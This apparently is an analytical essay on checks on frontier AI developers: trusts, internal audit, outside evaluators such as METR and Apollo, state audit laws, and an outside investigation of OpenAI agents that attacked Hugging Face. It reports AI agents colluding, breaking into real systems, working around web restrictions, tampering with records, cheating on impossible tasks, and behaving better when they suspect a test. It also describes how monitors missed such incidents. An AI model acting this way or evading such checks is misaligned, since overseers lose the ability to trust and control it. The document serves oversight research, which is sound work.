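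Anthropic's trustees have weaker financial ties to the company and are less under its control than the members of OpenAI's committee, but they have less direct power. They elect directors but cannot veto a release. If they thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model might be released before they succeeded. The trust chose Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix, in 2025. Neither is an AI safety researcher. The 2024 scaling policy required Anthropic to consult the trust before changing the policy, but it did not give the trustees a vote. There is no public record of the trust holding up a model.

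Anthropic's stockholders can also change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' agreement if a large enough majority votes for it. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic had not disclosed how large that majority had to be or published the trust agreement. The provision would be a reasonable safeguard against a badly run trust if the required majority were very large, but a smaller one might let a few big investors override the trustees when the trustees most wanted to act.

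### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The website's records showed the tip marked as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned about it from Anthropic on October 7.

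Two days later Anthropic published a review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It covers four kinds of behavior. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic attributed most of this to "persistence," meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

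An outsider would have had great difficulty finding the Philadelphia case, because the evidence that tied the form to Claude was in Anthropic's records. The website held the tip for 81 days, but nobody there had any reason to connect a piece of spam with an AI company. An evaluator who tested the model before its release in 2025 could not have seen the case, because it happened later, during Anthropic's internal use.

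Those records might have been just as useful to an outsider with permission to read them. Over the same summer, Anthropic was looking for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its first search missed an incident from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering Claude's transcripts for METR, and then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. One person reading each for a minute would need about 4,000 working years. A search that large has to be automated, and automated searches are good mainly at finding the kinds of behavior that somebody thought to describe.

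The August searches probably targeted the wrong kind of behavior to catch the false tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, describes monitors that searched recent tests of unreleased models for escapes from sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run risky tests. Anthropic was looking hard for a repeat of its last accident, but the false tip in its logs was a different problem. Haiku 4.5 had already been released, and it sent the form while using the web as instructed, without escaping from anything.

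The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to tell the police. If most of the delay came before anyone noticed, the company needed better monitoring. If employees knew for weeks, it needed a firm deadline for warning the people affected. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the police were angry that Anthropic had not told them for months. The delay did little damage because a spam filter outside Anthropic caught the tip. If detectives had believed it, they could have spent much of the 81 days investigating a false lead.

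Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organizations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are fair reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot check most of the company's assessment of its own mistakes. Anthropic did tell every affected government agency and brief the White House.

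### What insiders know and what they stand to lose

The false tip illustrates much of the case for internal safety staff. They know how the company uses its models, have the logs, and can work on a model while it is still in training. They can also act quickly. After the review, Anthropic cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). An outside body would have had to learn of the problem, establish its authority and negotiate. An internal researcher can also raise a tentative concern with a colleague, whereas an outside evaluator may need to write a formal finding first.

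But insiders can see a danger early and still not think it is serious. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its models to a cybersecurity test on June 27, 2026, weeks before Hugging Face reported the break-in. According to Not For Private Gain, they advised that stopping the test "was not required." They had better information than anyone outside and drew the wrong conclusion, much as NASA's managers did about foam strikes. One OpenAI employee acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while." People who have seen several small escapes do no harm may find the next one less alarming than an outsider would.

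Many employees of AI companies also hold shares whose value depends on the company staying ahead of its rivals, so a safety researcher who delays an important model may cost colleagues money as well as annoy them. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full legal power over the company, fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Employees had been about to sell shares at a very high valuation, and a collapse of the company would have ruined the sale. They may also have sincerely thought the board was wrong, since it gave them almost no explanation.

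Outside directors and trustees avoid some of these pressures, but they come from a small field. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, and then worked on AI safety for the US government. That experience should make Christiano much harder to fool than a retired executive. It also means that if the field's leading researchers share a mistaken belief, several supposedly separate bodies may hold it too.

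### Three lines of defense and internal audit

Banks and other large companies have a standard way of arranging internal checks, called the three lines of defense. The first line is the managers who run the business and are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the managers. The third is internal audit, which examines whether everyone else's controls work and reports directly to the board.

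AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett applied the three-lines model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The people who train and release AI models would manage the risks of their own work, and a separate risk team would challenge them. Auditors would look for risks that each group had assumed the other was handling. At Anthropic, for example, auditors might have asked whether any monitor covered released models that employees were using on the open web.

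Schuett argued for auditors at more length in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). A company's risk management can be ineffective without its managers realizing it, and the board may not find out if it hears only from those managers. Auditors who are independent of senior management can give the board a more accurate picture. They can also receive complaints from employees who do not trust their bosses. Schuett acknowledged that auditors cost money and slow people down, that their usefulness depends heavily on who they are, and that there is little evidence that the benefits appear in practice.

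Internal audit would suit OpenAI's committee particularly well. The committee can stop a release, but its members are part-time and management briefs them. A few auditors with full access to the company's logs would give it a second source of information. They would still be on OpenAI's payroll, but only the committee, not the executives whose work they criticized, could hire or dismiss them.

After the financial crisis of 2008, however, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that banks' three lines of defense had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security." Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk staff and auditors had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. Safety staff at an AI company could easily lack the status to challenge the researchers who build its best models. Auditors can also check only paperwork, as Chubu Electric's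 did.

An auditor at an AI company could test the company's monitors, which would be more useful than reading its policies. Suppose the auditor secretly planted 50 records of bad behavior among the company's real transcripts. If the monitors found only 35, they would probably be missing many real incidents too. If they found all 50, their miss rate for similar incidents would probably be below 6%. The test would work only for the kinds of misbehavior the auditor thought to plant, so it would help to let outsiders choose some of them.

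## Outside evaluators of AI models

Outside evaluators are non-government groups that test a developer's AI models or review its safety claims. Unlike internal auditors, they do not work for the developer. Outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest and bring different expertise, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The overview also describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the testers want to know.

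Two of the best-known evaluators are METR and Apollo Research. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own and studies whether agents could escape human control. Apollo tests models for deception. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release, to see whether it would fail on purpose. The model kept answering correctly.

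An outside evaluator can test a model before its release only if the developer provides it. So far developers have mostly done so voluntarily, on terms they negotiate with each evaluator.

### METR's review of four developers

In February 2026 METR began a pilot review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission, and how hard they would be to stop. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process in unusual detail, including its weaknesses.

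Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their raw chains of thought, which are the text a model writes before it answers. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how fast the models were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report.

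The review covered companies rather than particular models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. This approach suits dangers from a company's own use of its models, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the public report, although some earlier agreements had required it to submit its reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, and made minor changes to correct errors or add information.

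The companies could still influence what the public learned. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not announce that it had left. If 20 companies joined a review like this, six had serious problems, and three of those six left, 18% of the remaining companies would have serious problems, compared with 30% of the original group. Readers could not tell from the list of companies in the finished report whether any others had dropped out. METR could avoid this next time by naming the participants at the start, which would reveal nothing confidential about their models.

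Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. It stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. That assurance is useful because METR had seen the missing material, but readers have to trust its judgment.

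METR said that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to relatively few redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

An evaluator that hopes a company will invite it back has a reason to favor that company when deciding whether a borderline claim is defensible and relevant enough to include. A careful reviewer might leave out such claims anyway. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candor makes them more believable. QinetiQ showed no such candor when it approved the Nimrod's safety case while anxious to keep its customer.

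The National Transportation Safety Board also needs technical help from the companies it investigates, but it can subpoena their documents and restrict what they learn about the investigation, as it did with Boeing. In METR's pilot, only the company could cut off access.

### Money and the choice of evaluator

METR takes no funding from frontier AI developers, as Axios reported in Curi (2026), *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. This removes a dependency that NASA's safety offices had for decades. But METR's most valuable work requires access to unreleased models and company records, so a developer can still reward or punish it by granting or refusing access.

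The best evidence on what happens when checkers stop depending on the organizations they check comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

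The researchers left about half of the factories under the existing rules. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. The factories they audited reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories.

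A central fund would do little to make an evaluator that developers don't pay more independent of them, though it might help pay for more evaluators. The random assignment of auditors is more relevant, because a factory in the new system could not reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it or punish a strict one by choosing another. AI developers can still do both, even when an evaluator charges them nothing.

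An auditor in the experiment knew that someone else might measure the same chimney again. Other researchers can seldom check an outside evaluator's work on an unreleased model because they lack the same access. A developer could let a second team repeat a random sample of the tests before release. If one in ten of the first team's results were wrong, and the second team could recognize each error when it repeated the test, repeating 20 tests would reveal at least one error about 88% of the time.

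Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the 80% figure does not show what random assignment would achieve alone. Measuring emissions is also much more standardized than testing an AI model for deception. Gujarat had many auditors who could do roughly the same job, while only a few groups can evaluate a frontier model, and they have different specialties. Random assignment might therefore select an evaluator who is more independent but worse at finding the danger.

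Gujarat's factories also had a reason to respond to the more honest reports, because the auditors sent them to a regulator that could penalize or close a factory. METR's report went to the public and the companies, and METR had no power to make the companies change anything.

### The same small field

Evaluators and developers share information, and their staff also have personal and professional ties. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. METR, which ran the investigation, said its work had ended before Christiano joined. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

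Even people who write about regulating AI move between organizations in the field. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by more than a dozen people, advises California on carrying out its frontier AI law. Its contributor notes show that by publication one had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to California's emergency services office.

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading developers. Other critics object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. An evaluator who wants to stay on good terms with a developer may understate a danger, and one who joined the field out of fear of catastrophe may exaggerate it. Ties such as a marriage or a job change do not show that an evaluator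 has done either.

The larger risk may be that people with similar training look for the same dangers. Researchers who have spent years worrying about AI agents escaping human control will probably design good tests for that. They may be slower to think of an agent that does not escape but sends the police a false tip.

Evaluators from other fields might notice different problems. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defense contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities. This criticism is specific and useful, although Syphard has a commercial reason to find fault with existing evaluations because Booz Allen sells its own.

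Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would be eager to find faults, as a pilots' union is when it joins a crash investigation alongside an aircraft manufacturer. But developers would be especially reluctant to show rivals their unreleased models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, observe a waiting period. A waiting period would make it harder for a developer to reward a friendly evaluator with a job. It would also temporarily keep some of the few people who understand these models from checking them. Disclosure is much less restrictive, and it lets readers decide how much a connection matters.

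### What an evaluator can see

An evaluator who can only send a model questions and read its answers has black-box access. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine all of the model's internal activity and retrain it for experiments. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these distinctions with differences in how much the evaluator knows about the model and how long the tests can last.

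One proposal describes three levels of access for evaluators. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Evaluators might need grey-box access and substantial information for a large improvement in capabilities, and white-box access and comprehensive information if a model could do something entirely new or if the decision to release it depended on their results.

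Outside evaluators can be as short of time as they are of access. Apollo and Britain's government testers had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The longest option Charnock and colleagues describe is more than 20 business days, which would let evaluators design new tests and repeat any that went wrong. But a month-long evaluation can delay a release by a month, so the developer has a reason to keep it short.

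Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to infer details of its design. An evaluator who tests the safety filters will learn ways around them, and one who works with several companies could accidentally pass on trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by providing access through controlled software, keeping sensitive documents on site, and recording what evaluators do. Some automatic methods of protecting secrets are still too slow for very large models.

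A newer reason for deeper access is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5, in 52% of the samples where high scores might block the model's release, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. This makes its correct answers less reassuring.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of a model called o3 to measure how its behavior changed when it suspected it was being evaluated. When they removed passages expressing this suspicion, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could not edit the reasoning would have seen the 13.2% rate but could not have discovered the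 higher one.

A model may also recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs of this unstated awareness 6.5% of the time. The model mentioned its suspicion only 0.8% of the time. Examining internal activity requires white-box access.

A model's ability to recognize tests can make the developer's tests and outside evaluators' tests fail together. If the model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, five evaluators with black-box access could all wrongly conclude that it is safe, even if they have different funders and no personal ties to the developer. Adding an evaluator who can see or change how the model represents its situation would help more than adding a sixth who can only ask it questions.

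Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to what a developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it. This rule would keep up with new methods without needing to be rewritten. But on its own, it would give outsiders little access if the developer's staff had not looked inside the model either. Apollo therefore also proposes a minimum that includes raw chains of thought, internal activity, the ability to retrain the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from these rules, but the figures for o3 support its argument.

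### Borrowed methods

Evaluators also get some of their methods from developers. To test an AI agent, they need a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent.

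A poor harness can make a dangerous model look harmless, and so can a low limit on how much text the model can use. When Britain's AI Security Institute let models use ten times as much text in a set of hacking exercises, their performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest limit tested. An evaluator that set a lower limit would have underestimated what a patient attacker could do.

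Tests can also overestimate what a model can do. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had got credit for some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR corrected this mistake by checking its own results, and advice on improving the model's performance would not have helped.

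Codex could still become a shared weakness. If it handles some dangerous task badly, a developer and an evaluator who rely on it will both underestimate the model. The evaluator can reduce this risk by using Codex for one set of tests and its own harness for another. OpenAI's request allows this, since it treats Codex as a minimum. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that auditors should be able to choose what to measure, instead of only confirming results from methods the company selected.

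### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an outside review need to know how much the reviewers took on trust. To show this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can provide. That confidence depends on more than the evaluator's access to the model.

Level 1 matched the industry's best practice when the proposal was written. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly about a particular AI system. Level 2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine risks across the company more broadly. The proposal recommends Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

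At Levels 3 and 4, auditors would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted. At Level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the proposal, neither level is feasible yet, and research is needed to make them so.

METR's pilot, which began the following month, had some features of Level 2 because it examined each company's internal use of AI and drew on a lot of non-public information. But much of that information came from the companies. If one of them had falsified its records, as Chubu Electric did with its earthquake data, METR might well not have noticed. Nothing suggests that any company did so, but the top two levels are meant for that possibility.

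The proposal also warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. Stating such conditions could have limited the NASA panel's favorable 1996 review of shuttle management to the arrangement the panel had examined.

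The proposal also recommends an organization to audit the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new organization could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would serve a purpose similar to that of the repeated measurements in Gujarat. Standard contract terms would also make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

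Several of the proposal's contributors work at METR, Apollo and other groups that might do these audits. They therefore have an interest in making audits common, but much less interest in having their own work strictly inspected.

### Laws on outside assessment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess those risks, but they do not have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes many of the same duties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither state requires an independent audit.

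The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Companies that sign the code agree to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified outside evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few qualified evaluators.

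The code says outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. It is more specific about a company's own testers, whose access should include chains of thought and, where appropriate, the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels partly to clarify what "appropriate" access means for outside evaluators.

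Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Every year, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the law. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report.

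The auditor will mainly check whether the developer follows its own safety plan. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards." Such an audit would catch a company that promised to test its models for a danger and then did not. But if the plan left out the danger, the company could pass the audit, much as a Navy crew could meet a faulty standard and still be unsafe.

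The developer chooses its own auditor. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also let the developer pay the auditor, although neither could have a financial interest in the other and the fee could not depend on the result. These rules prevent outright bribery, but Gujarat's experience suggests that they may not be enough. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on its findings can still worry about whether the developer will hire it again.

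Developers will have strong reasons to prefer a lenient auditor. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. The fines are small by comparison. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to be audited.

Massachusetts may go further. In July its Senate added AI rules to a $575 million economic development bill, as the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported in *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules would require a yearly audit like the one in Illinois and outside evaluations of the developer's models at least every 120 days. The amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), sets out what the evaluators must do.

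Outside evaluators would have to assess each type of catastrophic risk themselves, with access to the developer's most capable models. They would also review the developer's risk report and say whether they disagreed with any of it. This is much better than checking whether the developer has followed its plan, because the evaluators could find fault with the plan.

The bill would also fix two weaknesses in METR's pilot. Developers could not quietly avoid an evaluation, because the law would require it. Evaluators would publish their own reports, and a developer could remove material only for certain reasons, such as to protect trade secrets or public safety. Evaluators would also judge whether the developer's redactions to its own risk report were appropriate.

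The bill's funding rules only partly follow the system tested in Gujarat. Evaluators could not depend financially on the developer, and they would have to tell the attorney general who funded them. The attorney general would look for government money or arrange a common pool, but if neither existed, the developer could pay market rates. Each developer would be evaluated every 120 days, or at least three times a year, and the steady fees could be enough to make a small evaluator financially dependent on the developer, which the bill forbids.

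The House version of the bill contains none of these AI rules. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by early December, and that the bill will die if they do not finish by January 5. Anthropic supports the Senate's AI rules. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI opposes them and suggested yearly audits like those in Illinois. OpenAI also warned against "fragmented oversight" across the country. Different rules in every state would waste effort, and Congress has its own proposals, but a yearly audit could easily miss several generations of models.

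Even under the Massachusetts bill, developers would choose their own evaluators. The attorney general would set standards for evaluators, could rate them publicly, and would explore licensing them. Once there was a list of qualified evaluators, the state could assign one to each developer. With so few evaluators, the state would probably have to match them by specialty rather than at random, but a developer could no longer drop an evaluator for being too strict.

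## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers, who took no payment, study how the agents had behaved. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found, how they worked and what OpenAI's terms kept them from examining.

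### Six days at OpenAI

The two sides reached an agreement on July 29, and the researchers started work at OpenAI that evening. The plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. It had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, so it could easily have missed agents that contributed in less obvious ways.

The researchers noted gaps like this in their drafts, and OpenAI twice invited them back for two more days. On the last visit, in mid-August, it gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set and brought the total to about 1,300. Over the six days they also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

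To test whether they had the right transcripts, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages that agents had exchanged and looked for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a meaningful check on OpenAI's selection of transcripts, although OpenAI also supplied the messages.

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence, inserting false entries into about 7% of the transcripts. The entries the researchers found were all small, obvious experiments, but more skillful tampering would have been harder to spot. OpenAI also did not save the messages until July 20, and by then agents had enough access to its systems that they could probably have deleted some. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that they had.

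At Bradken and Chubu Electric, people had falsified the records. But OpenAI could in good faith have handed over everything it had and still given the researchers false evidence.

### What the terms left out

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. The researchers agreed to answer seven questions about that period: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how much they worked together, and whether the exercises had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The researchers found that the exercises had, because perhaps 30% to 40% of them had no permitted solution and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

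Everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers also could not examine similar behavior during training, which went back to May, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

METR had asked for much more in a proposal it published the day before the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators would try to trace the misbehavior to its origins and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was a narrower inquiry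 of this kind. Six of its seven questions resembled ones in METR's proposal, but it left out the questions about where the behavior came from and how to stop it.

The researchers also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the attack, but it ruled out experiments on why the model behaved as it did.

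Such experiments can change the conclusion. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Based on the models' written reasoning, it said they had apparently believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic later reran one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in its transcript after editing the evidence about whether the systems were real. Clearer evidence that they were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

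Wijk and colleagues had to rely largely on that kind of evidence to judge the OpenAI agents' motives. They could read what the research model had written but could not test whether it would have acted differently if the facts had been different.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning in a private report, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model had been trained and used, which might have helped outsiders work out a cause. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

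### The model that read the evidence

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. If they averaged two million tokens each, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65 working years to read them all. OpenAI gave the researchers free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its publicly available models, and they used roughly $400,000 worth. By the last visit, they could process 400 million tokens a minute with it, enough in principle to cover the whole set in about seven minutes.

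But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it.

Older industries have no real equivalent of this dependency. Their investigators have often relied on a manufacturer's engineers, records and test results, but plane crash investigators don't have to use another copy of the suspect part to read the flight recorder. The researchers also needed OpenAI's permission to use the tool properly, because the model's safety filters interfered with analyzing hacking until OpenAI provided a version without them.

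Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to read. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and the researchers had to take a good deal on trust. Some of it was wrong. One copy left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results could also depend heavily on how strictly the model applied a definition. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their records, but earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%.

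GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocuous description. The copy that summarized this did not make clear that it was deceptive. When the researchers had a second copy review the summary, it suggested the first might have made the behavior sound too serious, because other agents had approved it.

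Wijk and colleagues worried that this had made the agents seem more honest, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They saw no sign of it but were not confident they would have noticed. Other copies of the model had knowingly taken part in forbidden activity with other agents, and reading about this might have made the copies doing the analysis more inclined to collude.

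The researchers thought a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes. They were less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident that people could read through themselves. Thousands of messages and actions provide strong evidence that the agents were in contact and attacked Hugging Face. The researchers' account of how honest the agents were depends much more on the judgment of whoever reads the evidence.

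### Would another company's model help?

Before this incident, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had measured how often language models make the same mistakes. It compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

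Some of that agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would fool many people too. But models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. The more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

In a second study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Struber and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. When models graded one another's answers, they favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

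These experiments used much weaker models than today's, and mostly short questions with known answers. Their figures may not apply to reading millions of words for signs of deception. Anthropic's review of its own incidents provides more direct evidence. The company tested whether new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught three of the incidents. The monitors caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the model's surroundings were simulated and so nobody was being harmed.

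Using another company's model would probably help, but less than it might seem. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol misses 20% of the deceptive passages in a set of transcripts, and a rival's model also misses 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% of the passages would be missed by both. If the rival's model missed half of the passages that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, 10% would be missed by both, which is half of what either model would miss alone.

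A second model would also make it less likely that the model reading the transcripts was covering for copies of itself. But OpenAI would have to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts, though it would not let the public see more than 30 excerpts. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own computers. The best open models are some months behind, so they might make more mistakes, but they could still notice things that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

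Changing what the model reads might help as much as changing the model, since the same model judged better when it had not followed the agent's line of thought. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the incident model had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognize the systems as real.

Investigators could therefore have one copy read only an agent's actions and another read its reasoning as well, then closely examine any case where the two disagreed. This would not always work, since Wijk and colleagues often found individual passages hard to interpret without a lot of context. But it would take few resources and require nothing from a competitor.

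### A narrow investigation or none

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how their work would be scored. This corrected OpenAI's first account, as reported by The Decoder, that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the exercises. Locking up the solutions would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason to attack.

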